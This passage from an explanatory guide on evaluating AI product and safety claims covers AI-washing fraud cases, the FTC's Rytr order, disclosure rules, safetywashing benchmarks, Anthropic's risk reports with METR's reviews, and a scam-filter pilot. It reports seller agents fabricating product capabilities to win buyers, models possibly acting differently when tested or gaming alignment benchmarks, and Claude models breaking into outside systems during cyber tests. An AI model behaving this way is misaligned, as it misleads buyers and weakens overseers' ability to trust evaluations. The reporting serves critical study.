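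Prosecutors have had to rely on the behaviour of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, to show that he knew his claims were false. The app promised to "skip the checkout". A user who found a pair of sneakers tapped once, and AI supposedly chose the size, entered the address and paid. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes Saniger's indictment. He allegedly told investors that the AI worked without human intervention except in "edge cases", while hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

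Saniger's alleged secrecy about Nate's automation rate makes it hard to defend the claim as optimism about a product that was nearly ready, even though Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it. A company dashboard showed that the rate was effectively zero. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard, told employees to keep the rate secret and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. If prosecutors can prove this, it would be strong evidence that he knew the rate and that the claim was not an honest or careless mistake.

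Saniger raised about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets, brought a parallel civil case. The allegations have not been proved. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and no verdict has been reported since.

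Fraud at an AI company may not involve its AI. The founder of another AI start-up, Joonko, pleaded guilty after raising about $27 million with false claims about its customers and revenue, as The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* reports. A buyer has good reason to distrust the company's figures after such a plea, but can learn little from it about the software.

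### Do buyers care whether a product uses AI?

Nate's shoppers presumably got their sneakers, and many wouldn't have minded that a person had typed in the address. Its investors were paying for a business that could grow without hiring more people, so the same claim was far more important to them. A claim can be material to one audience and not to another. (A shopper might still object to strangers handling their card details.)

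In an experiment reported in *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that either claimed to use AI or denied it. In the story, the customer fell ill some months later, found that the policy covered less than expected, and learned whether AI had calculated the coverage. Participants then rated their attitude to the company from 1 to 7.

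| | AI calculated the coverage | AI did not |
|---|---|---|
| The company said it used AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.44 (false boast) |
| The company said it did not | 2.12 (hidden AI) | 3.39 (honest) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla concluded that people punish companies for hiding AI use but not for falsely claiming it. They compared companies that had made the same statement. Among companies that denied using AI, the one that lied scored 1.27 points lower than the honest one. Among companies that said they used AI, the one that lied scored about the same as the honest one.

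The answer changes if we compare companies that did the same thing, because falsely claiming to use AI then did more damage than hiding its use. Of the two companies that used no AI, the one that claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower. Of the two that used AI, the one that hid it scored only 0.37 points lower. The most natural explanation for the four scores is that participants disliked AI in health insurance, so they marked down every company except the one that neither used it nor claimed to.

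A direct comparison favours false boasts about AI over hidden AI use by 0.32 points, but a rough calculation from the published averages puts that difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment is decent evidence that hidden AI use matters to people who buy health insurance, but weak evidence that they forgive boasts. It also doesn't measure whether a boast increases sales, because participants gave their ratings after learning the truth. In the experiment with the ordinary office mouse, an AI label raised people's expectations before they used the mouse, which is when a purchase happens.

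### Rytr and tools that others might misuse

Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, from emails to song lyrics. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", wrote product reviews from a few keywords or just a product's name. The FTC brought a case against the company in September 2024, and its final order that December banned Rytr from selling any service that generates reviews. A year later, the FTC set the order aside.

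The complaint was about people who might read the reviews Rytr generated for its subscribers. As summarised in the Federal Register (2024), it accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Nobody alleged that Rytr had deceived the subscribers, who got the reviews they paid for.

The case for the order began with the tool's design. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, stressed in its comment on the case that users didn't have to say anything about their experience with a product. The tool added the details itself. One draft in the FTC's complaint is written as if by a loyal client who has tried many other roofing services. Anyone who posted such a draft unchanged would almost certainly be posting a fake review.

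The scale was also suspicious. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. Even if the larger groups include the smaller ones, these subscribers generated over 380,000 reviews in total. The function had existed for about three and a half years, so 10,000 reviews works out to about eight a day. Rytr could produce three variants at a time, so a subscriber might have made fewer than three requests a day, but few honest customers have even that many purchases to review.

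Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented along with Commissioner Holyoak. He pointed out that the complaint didn't identify any published review. He argued that almost any tool can help someone deceive, including pencils and word processors, and that the law shouldn't ban a tool with lawful uses just because it also has unlawful ones. A customer who finds writing difficult, for example, could use Rytr for a first draft and then correct it. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's decision on Betamax video recorders, which people could use to copy television programmes illegally.

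Holyoak disputed the charge of unfairness, arguing that substantial injury was speculative with no evidence that a draft had reached any consumer. TechNet, a technology trade group, called the action "overbroad". The FTC replied that the action was "narrowly focused" on the facts, including the number of reviews, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*.

The FTC adopted the dissenters' view in December 2025, after the White House's AI Action Plan told it to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for deception by its customers: it supplied deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to deceive. The FTC concluded that the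 complaint against Rytr fitted none of them.

The FTC based its reversal on the original complaint, without new evidence. Rytr settled in 2024 and agreed to the reversal in 2025, so no court ruled on either position. Ferguson was right that the complaint lacked proof that any review had deceived anyone. His comparison with pencils is weaker, because Rytr's tool generated made-up details, such as two years as a satisfied client, and a pencil can't do that. The FTC could probably have brought a stronger case, even under its current test, by matching drafts in Rytr's records to published reviews and showing that Rytr's staff had noticed what the heaviest users were doing.

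The reversal does not protect a supplier that writes false claims for others. In the Active Listening case, the FTC brought a "means and instrumentalities" charge against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, and DLA Piper notes that the charge fits the first of the three situations. So if a software company gives a camera maker a false detection rate to print on the box, both may be liable.

### When an AI agent writes the false claim

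The four states of mind presuppose that a person chose the words. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI agents write product descriptions and other AI agents choose products based on them. They tested ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, running each platform's tools on the same targets to find out which of 360 questions per platform each tool could answer.

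Each tool then got a seller agent, which saw the tool's original description, its input settings, one real record of its output, all competing descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. The seller's only objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. Sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were two commercial coding agents that saw only the descriptions.

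All five models used as sellers wrote increasingly boastful descriptions. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers still mostly found tools that worked. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote final Amazon descriptions that listed an average of 4.7 kinds of data missing from the record it had seen, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Its descriptions became so alike that buyers usually picked the first tool in the list. Their success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, and random choice would have given 28%.

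In a small-scale version of Akerlof's market for lemons, the best Amazon tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 11%, while customers began choosing tools that could answer almost nothing.

Tang and colleagues distinguish inaccurate claims from unsupported ones, which a buyer can't tell apart. A claim is inaccurate if the tool fails to return the claimed data for most targets, and unsupported if the seller's own evidence contradicts it. They use the second measure to judge honesty. This is sensible but imperfect, because a seller saw only one output record, and data missing from that record might appear in another.

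The FTC wouldn't need to decide whether a language model can intend to deceive, because the vendor published the description and deception doesn't depend on intent. Fraud, however, would depend on what people at the company knew. A vendor that lets an agent rewrite its listing and never checks the result seems careless. If it learns that the listing promises data its tool can't deliver, but leaves it up because sales have improved, it seems reckless or worse. It isn't yet clear how courts will treat the cases in between.

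Carelessness is harder to excuse when a simple precaution is available. When Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only data that their tools return, the exaggeration became mild. They warn that such instructions haven't reliably prevented fabrication in other studies, so a vendor should also check each new description against its tool's output before publishing it. Real buyers may be somewhat safer than the ones in the experiment, who couldn't see prices, vendors' names or how often others had used a tool.

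### How far a disclosure cures a claim

Sellers accused of deception often point to a warning they gave somewhere. The strength of that defense depends on what buyers believed when they decided to pay. DiResta reports that the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy requires a disclosure to be clear, conspicuous and sufficient to change consumers' expectations, which rules out disclosures in fine print or terms of service.

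A seller can test whether an ad deceives buyers by showing different versions of it to different groups of people. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fall-detection camera can't see into the bathroom. The seller shows each version of the ad to 100 people and asks whether the camera would detect a fall in the bathroom.

| Version of the ad | People who wrongly say yes |
|---|---|
| "Detects 99% of falls", with no warning | 70 |
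| The same, with the limit explained only in the manual | 70 |
| The same, with a grey footnote | 63 |
| "Detects 99% of falls in rooms with a camera. Does not cover bathrooms." | 9 |

The footnote is accurate, but it changes almost nobody's mind. Only the last version is likely to satisfy a regulator, and it is the only one that would prompt a family to put an alarm cord in the bathroom.

Even a prominent warning can come too late. Cleo AI offered cash advances and used AI to decide how much each subscriber could get. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $17 million over allegations that included failing to disclose important facts about the amount and timing of the advances when people subscribed, according to Kim, a lawyer at Covington. A subscriber who learns the real amount after signing up has already paid, as has a school that discovers a weapons scanner's limits in the first year of a four-year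 contract.

A warning that contradicts the headline doesn't help, however prominent it is. Adding "in rooms with a camera" to "detects 99% of falls" narrows the claim to something that may be true. But "may not detect all falls" contradicts "never miss a fall", and a reader has no reason to believe the warning over the headline. The FTC has long held that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one, so the seller has to change the headline. It took the same view of consent in the Active Listening case, where the firms said that consumers had "opted in" when they had only accepted an app's compulsory terms of service.

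A warning also has to address the particular claim that misleads. Glaze's makers warn that their cloak isn't a permanent solution. That warning is about future protection, so it doesn't qualify their statement that cropping, compressing or adding noise won't break the cloak today.

A badly placed warning can even count against the seller, because it is evidence of what the company knew. If the manual says that the camera misses falls in the dark and the ad promises protection "day and night", the company can hardly claim an honest mistake. It may only have been careless, if the marketing department never read the manual. But if somebody showed the marketing department that page and the ad kept running, it is much easier to argue that the company knew the claim was false.

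## Judge AI developers' claims about their own safety

Companies that build AI models also make safety claims. They may call a model "safe", rate the risk of a catastrophe as "low", or list a chatbot as suitable for children. The questions that apply to a fall camera also apply to these claims.

| Claim | What it should specify | Evidence that would support it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
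| "Safe" | Safe from which harm, and for whom | Tests for that harm, including by people trying to cause it, and a record of incidents since release | The score behind it measures general ability |
| "Low risk" | The risk of what, from which models and over what period | An argument whose steps outsiders can check, and a record of near misses | It holds only because today's model can't do much damage |
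| "Suitable for children" | Which ages, and whether an adult is present | Tests of long conversations with accounts registered to children, and a record of complaints | Parents take an age rating for a test result |

### Safetywashing

Developers often cite scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as evidence that their models are safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these scores go up just because models get better at everything. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

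The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ordinary ability, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and combined each model's 12 results into a weighted sum, choosing the weights that made the sum vary most from model to model. This sum, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

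| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
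| WMDP, biosecurity | *Lacking* knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three benchmarks in the table are no more distinct from general ability than another ability test would be. Ren and colleagues found the same for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks in the table.

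One of their examples concerns calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which in a simple version is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A lower score is better. Three invented models serve as an illustration.

| Model | How often it is right | Confidence it states | Brier score |
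|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10 |

Model A's stated confidence perfectly matches its accuracy, while model C always states complete confidence, even when it is wrong. C still gets a much better Brier score, because that score combines calibration with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, among real language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

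A warning from a benchmark's creators doesn't always prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are given in the text. These questions are included only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, and scores on them have a 77% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has nevertheless presented these scores as a measure of safety.

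One good objection to the paper is that someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine benefits from a true answer whether it came from safety research or from a bigger model. This shows that the improvement is useful, but not that the company described it accurately. The same increase in ability may also have given the model more knowledge useful for weapons.

A benchmark that tracks ability can still be useful for comparing two ways of training the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but argue that people tend to stop following such rules of use once a benchmark becomes popular. Their estimate of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. But few buyers would take a high GPQA score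 as a promise of safety.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and correlations change. Some tests of resistance to misleading text may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but they tracked it by the time of the study. A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a random number generator would also have one.

Researchers have since questioned whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that only about one in six used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead in "harmlessness" is due to chance.

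Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about the alignment tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which check whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If it has, a rising score reflects neither safety nor general ability.

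A test can also become too easy. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research have saturated, meaning the models now score near the top. A saturated test can't support a claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability.

### Probably right and poorly supported

A large developer's case includes more than benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists them as misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the first risk "low", up from "very low" in February, though it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

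Anthropic's argument on misalignment has eight parts. It claims, for example, that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light. It also says that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. These claims are far more specific than calling the models "safe", and a critic can challenge any of them.

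In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

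These findings are compatible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden tendency. The table compares what happens with no safety test and with each of three tests that never raise a false alarm but differ in how many dangerous models they catch.

| Dangerous models that the test catches | Models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is harmless |
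|---|---|---|
| No test | 1,000 | 98.0% |
| 2 of 20, because most can tell that it is a test | 998 | 98.2% |
| 10 of 20 | 990 | 99.0% |
| 19 of 20 | 981 | 99.9% |

A developer that calls a model "probably harmless" after it passes the test will be right at least 98% of the time, however poor the test. In the second row, nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption that dangerous models are rare. The remaining risk is what matters for a catastrophe, and it is about 18 times as high in the second row as in the last.

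METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. If a model is low-risk because it can't do much, that conclusion no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it. Good safeguards might carry over to the next model, at least for a while.

An earlier METR review is an even clearer example. In February 2026, Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

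Anthropic could fairly answer that it concedes much of this in its August report. It says there that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, may recognise tests more often, and may suddenly change in their abilities or tendencies as they grow. Listing weaknesses openly is a good reason to think a company is honest, but it doesn't fill the gaps, and a reader who sees only the word "low" won't know about them.

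Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's wider record by pointing to sacrifices it has made for safety. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he mentions its support for state AI laws and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. He says the company's strategy is to show that responsible development is possible and so raise standards across the industry. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, and so evidence against deception, but a sincere company can still underestimate a risk.

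### What a reviewer may see and publish

An outside review is worth less if the company controls what the reviewer sees or publishes. METR called the October review "relatively lightweight". It relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter the conclusions. The published criticism supports that account, though readers couldn't have known about a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

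For a second assessment, in November, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, and METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence left out. Still, nobody outside the two organisations can check how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

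The extra access also revealed a difference in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

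The public sentence may be literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would guess from "not yet" that the company thought it might already have passed that point. The difference mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. "About two, and possibly more" would have been just as short and much more informative.

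### Incidents as evidence

Real incidents can test a safety claim in ways that a benchmark can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

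Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out some tests that had also been online, and the company found the fourth only while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search provides much stronger evidence than the first, but how strong depends on how many incidents the scan and Claude would miss.

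None of this refutes a "low" rating, because the rating was for catastrophes and these incidents weren't catastrophes. They are evidence of how the models behave, though, and Anthropic's explanation of them changed. Mowshowitz reports that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

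The configuration error explains how Claude got online but doesn't fully explain what it did there, so the second account is more convincing. A developer that attributes an incident only to its test set-up should be able to show that a well-behaved model would have done the same thing.

### A chatbot listed as suitable for children

Parents can't read a 186-page report before every download, and many will rely on an age rating. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, had a 12+ rating in Apple's App Store until the summer of 2024. Later that year, Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one of the characters and took his own life. Her complaint alleged that the company had marketed a dangerous product as suitable for children.

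The evidence behind such a rating is weak. Apple bases its ratings on the developer's answers to a questionnaire about the app's content. A questionnaire may work for a puzzle game, whose content is fixed, but a chatbot writes new content for every user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle, so no court has decided whether the rating was deceptive or whether the app caused the boy's death.

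In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects that chatbots acting as companions have on children. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

A good test must cover heavy use. Suppose a developer advertises that 99.9% of its chatbot's replies are suitable for a 13-year-old (an invented figure). A child who gets 200 replies a day would still see an unsuitable one every five days on average. If the failures are concentrated in long conversations with unhappy children, those children would see far more of them, and a test of single questions would miss the problem.

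### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began a wider investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

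The details come from a single unnamed source. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to question executives under oath. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic.

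The marketing materials may be the most important item. A security failure isn't deceptive in itself, but it can help show that an earlier claim was false or that the company had no reasonable basis for it. The FTC can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what internal documents show its staff knew on the same date.

A subpoena is a way to gather evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of deception. Neither the investigation nor the lack of a charge proves whether the companies' safety claims are true.

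### When steering a model's answers might be deceptive

The FTC has also proposed applying the law on deception to the answers AI models give. *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July, argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output in ways they wouldn't reasonably expect and doesn't tell them. This would apply even if the company steered the output to comply with a state law. The FTC gives Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act as an example.

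The proposal stems from an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The order directed the FTC to explain how federal law applies to AI models, particularly how it might conflict with state laws that require companies to alter accurate outputs.

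According to FKKS's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have spent years advertising their products as tools that give the best and most reliable answer they can, so a user who gets a deliberately altered answer hasn't received what the company promised. Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says that technical errors and hallucinations, by contrast, wouldn't automatically break the law.

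The principle is easy to accept in a commercial case. Suppose a company promises that its travel assistant will find the cheapest flight, but the assistant secretly favours an airline that pays the company. The company would be misleading travellers about something that matters to them, even if every price on the screen was correct.

Whether a developer has "suppressed accuracy" is harder to judge when people disagree about what the accurate answer is. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and the model has learned from past decisions that were biased against women. If the developer corrects the ranking, it will predict less well whom the firm would have hired in the past, but possibly predict better who would do the job well. Whether the correction suppresses accuracy depends on which prediction the employer thought it was buying. An agency that makes this judgement about political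 or historical questions would also come close to deciding which opinions a model may express, which raises concerns about free speech.

Safety measures pose a similar problem. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison is deliberately withholding an accurate answer, but most users probably expect this and wouldn't be misled. They may not expect a deliberately vague answer with no notice that something was left out. An open refusal is legally safer and lets someone with a legitimate question look elsewhere.

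Companies could avoid the problem by prominently telling users how they steer their models, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026).

*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, from the law firm Steptoe, calls the proposal a "significant new theory" because the FTC would look beyond false statements about a product to how the company designed and trained it. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that conflict with it. This is the most contestable part, since a company could often satisfy both by following the state law and telling users that it does. The two laws would directly conflict only if no honest disclosure could correct users' expectations, or if the state law prevented such a disclosure.

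The FTC approved the proposal 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), and took comments until 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) records that the FTC moved on to processing the comments, but lists no final version. Even a final statement would be non-binding guidance, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

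## Decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the product

Schools and families usually have to decide what to do about a product long before a regulator does. The right response depends on whether the product works, whether it leaves anyone worse off, and whether the seller's claims misled buyers.

| Does it work? | Is anyone worse off? | Did the claims mislead buyers? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
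| Yes | No | No | Keep it, and test again after every major update |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep it if it is worth the price, make the seller correct the claim, and refund anyone who paid for a missing feature |
| Yes | Yes | No | Narrow the use until nobody is worse off, or stop if that is impossible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the harmful use, correct the claim, and let customers leave with a refund |
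| No | No | No | Drop it when convenient |
| No | No | Yes | Correct the claim and refund everyone |
| No | Yes | No | Stop at once, and bring back whatever it replaced |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stop at once, refund everyone, and warn the people who relied on it |

Restricting a product often means changing who or what it is used on. Madison Square Garden, for example, could keep using face recognition on people it has banned for violence but stop using it on lawyers.

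If someone is likely to get badly hurt while the investigation goes on, the buyer should suspend the product first and resolve questions about its accuracy later. A school district should do this if it can't explain why armed police responded to a cancelled alert. So should a care home that gave up hourly night checks when it bought fall cameras and now doubts that the cameras work. The home should also resume the checks that same evening.

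Before switching a product off, the buyer has to compare it with whatever would immediately replace it. A false claim alone doesn't justify switching it off. A fall camera that catches 80% of falls instead of the promised 99% may still be the only thing in the flat that would call for help. A successful attack on a product isn't enough reason either if most of the people it protects against don't use that attack.

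### A scam-call filter, from claim to verdict

Suppose a phone company is considering an AI filter that scores every incoming call and blocks those that look like scams. The seller claims that it stops eight in ten scam calls to home phones. The claim is specific enough to test, and the seller supports it with a test on old recordings. The company tries the filter on a month of its own traffic, 1,000,000 calls that include 10,000 scams. The filter misses 20% of the scams and blocks 1% of the legitimate calls.

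| | Filter blocks it | Phone rings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Genuine | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 17,900 | 982,100 | 1,000,000 |

The seller's claim is true, but only 45% of the calls the filter blocks are scams. The other 55% are genuine calls.

Scammers can also call again. A scammer who calls the same person from five different numbers gets through at least once 67% of the time, if the calls are independent. The company should count how many customers scammers reach and how much money those customers lose, as well as how many calls the filter blocks.

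Customers may become more trusting of calls that get through. But the filter cuts the number of scam calls that ring by 80%, so customers would lose more money than they did without it only if they fell for the remaining ones more than five times as often. That seems unlikely, so the blocked genuine calls are the bigger worry. A blocked appointment reminder may not matter much, but a hospital might be calling to offer an earlier operation, and the patient would never find out because the phone didn't ring.

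The filter works and the seller has described it honestly, but it leaves some people worse off. The company should narrow its use, most easily by sending suspicious calls to voicemail. If 70% of genuine callers leave a message that the customer hears the same day, the number of lost genuine calls falls from 9,900 to 2,970. If 5% of the scammers also leave messages, customers will hear 400 scam messages. The company could reduce the losses further by always letting through calls from local hospitals and numbers in the customer's address book, although a scammer who fakes a hospital's number would also get through. It could then reasonably keep the filter.

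Now suppose the advertisement had promised "99% protection". Most customers would take this to mean that the filter stops 99 scams in 100, but it stops only 80. The seller might answer that the filter classifies 98.8% of all calls correctly, which rounds to 99%, but a filter that blocked nothing would classify 99.0% correctly.

The false promise doesn't make the filter less useful to a company that needed most scam calls stopped. If the filter sends suspected scam calls to voicemail, the company can keep it, but the seller should correct the claim and offer refunds to customers who paid for a filter that stops 99% of scam calls. If the filter blocks calls outright, the false promise makes things worse, because a customer who believes it has less reason to suspect that the filter blocked a call they were expecting.

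### How to run the pilot

The phone company can learn much more from a pilot if it switches the filter on for only some customers. Suppose 20,000 customers volunteer, and the company randomly assigns half of them to get the filter. For the other half, the software only records which calls it would have stopped. Each group receives 500,000 calls a month.

The group without active filtering shows what would have happened anyway. It also makes false alarms easy to study, because flagged calls still ring and the customer can say who was calling. Asking customers who made each of 300 randomly chosen flagged calls would show what share were scams, to within about six percentage points.

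Scams that the filter misses are harder to find. Only 0.2% of the calls it lets through are scams, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. The company would do better to ask customers to report scam calls and to have testers stage fake ones, changing their approach whenever the filter stops them. Customers won't report every scam, especially those that fooled them, so the staged calls are an important check.

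A buyer can easily misjudge a product from an incomplete log. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* cites an investigation by the television station NBC 5, which found that weapons scanners falsely flagged laptops more than 85,000 times between August 2023 and April 2024 and detected five knives. Those numbers suggest a heavy burden of false alarms, but a buyer can't tell from them how many knives the scanners missed.

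The pilot also has to last long enough to measure the outcome that matters. If one in every 1,000 scam calls that ring costs a customer money, the unfiltered group would have about five victims in a month and the filtered group about one. Chance could easily produce a gap like that. After six months the expected numbers would be 30 and 6, a gap that chance is much less likely to produce.

The company should test the filter on its own customers' calls because the seller's recordings may differ from them in ways that matter. For example, a filter trained mostly on domestic calls might flag relatives who call from abroad. An average error rate would hide this if few customers have family overseas, so the company should measure the error rate for those customers separately.

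Before it sees any results, it should also write down what it will do in response to each possible one. Otherwise a manager who has spent months on the project may see a miss rate of 45% and decide that the aim was always to stop half of all scams. These thresholds are invented, for a filter that uses voicemail.

| Measure | Keep | Restrict | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls stopped | At least 75% | 50% to 75% | Under 50% |
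| Genuine calls sent to voicemail | Up to 1.5% | 1.5% to 3% | Over 3% |
| Urgent hospital calls that a patient misses | None | | One, until someone has fixed the cause |

The plan should name a person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, who can switch the filter off without asking the seller or a committee. They should try the switch once before the pilot starts. Kenwood is also a reason to check that a decision to stop reaches everyone who might act on an alert.

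### What 300 clean trials prove

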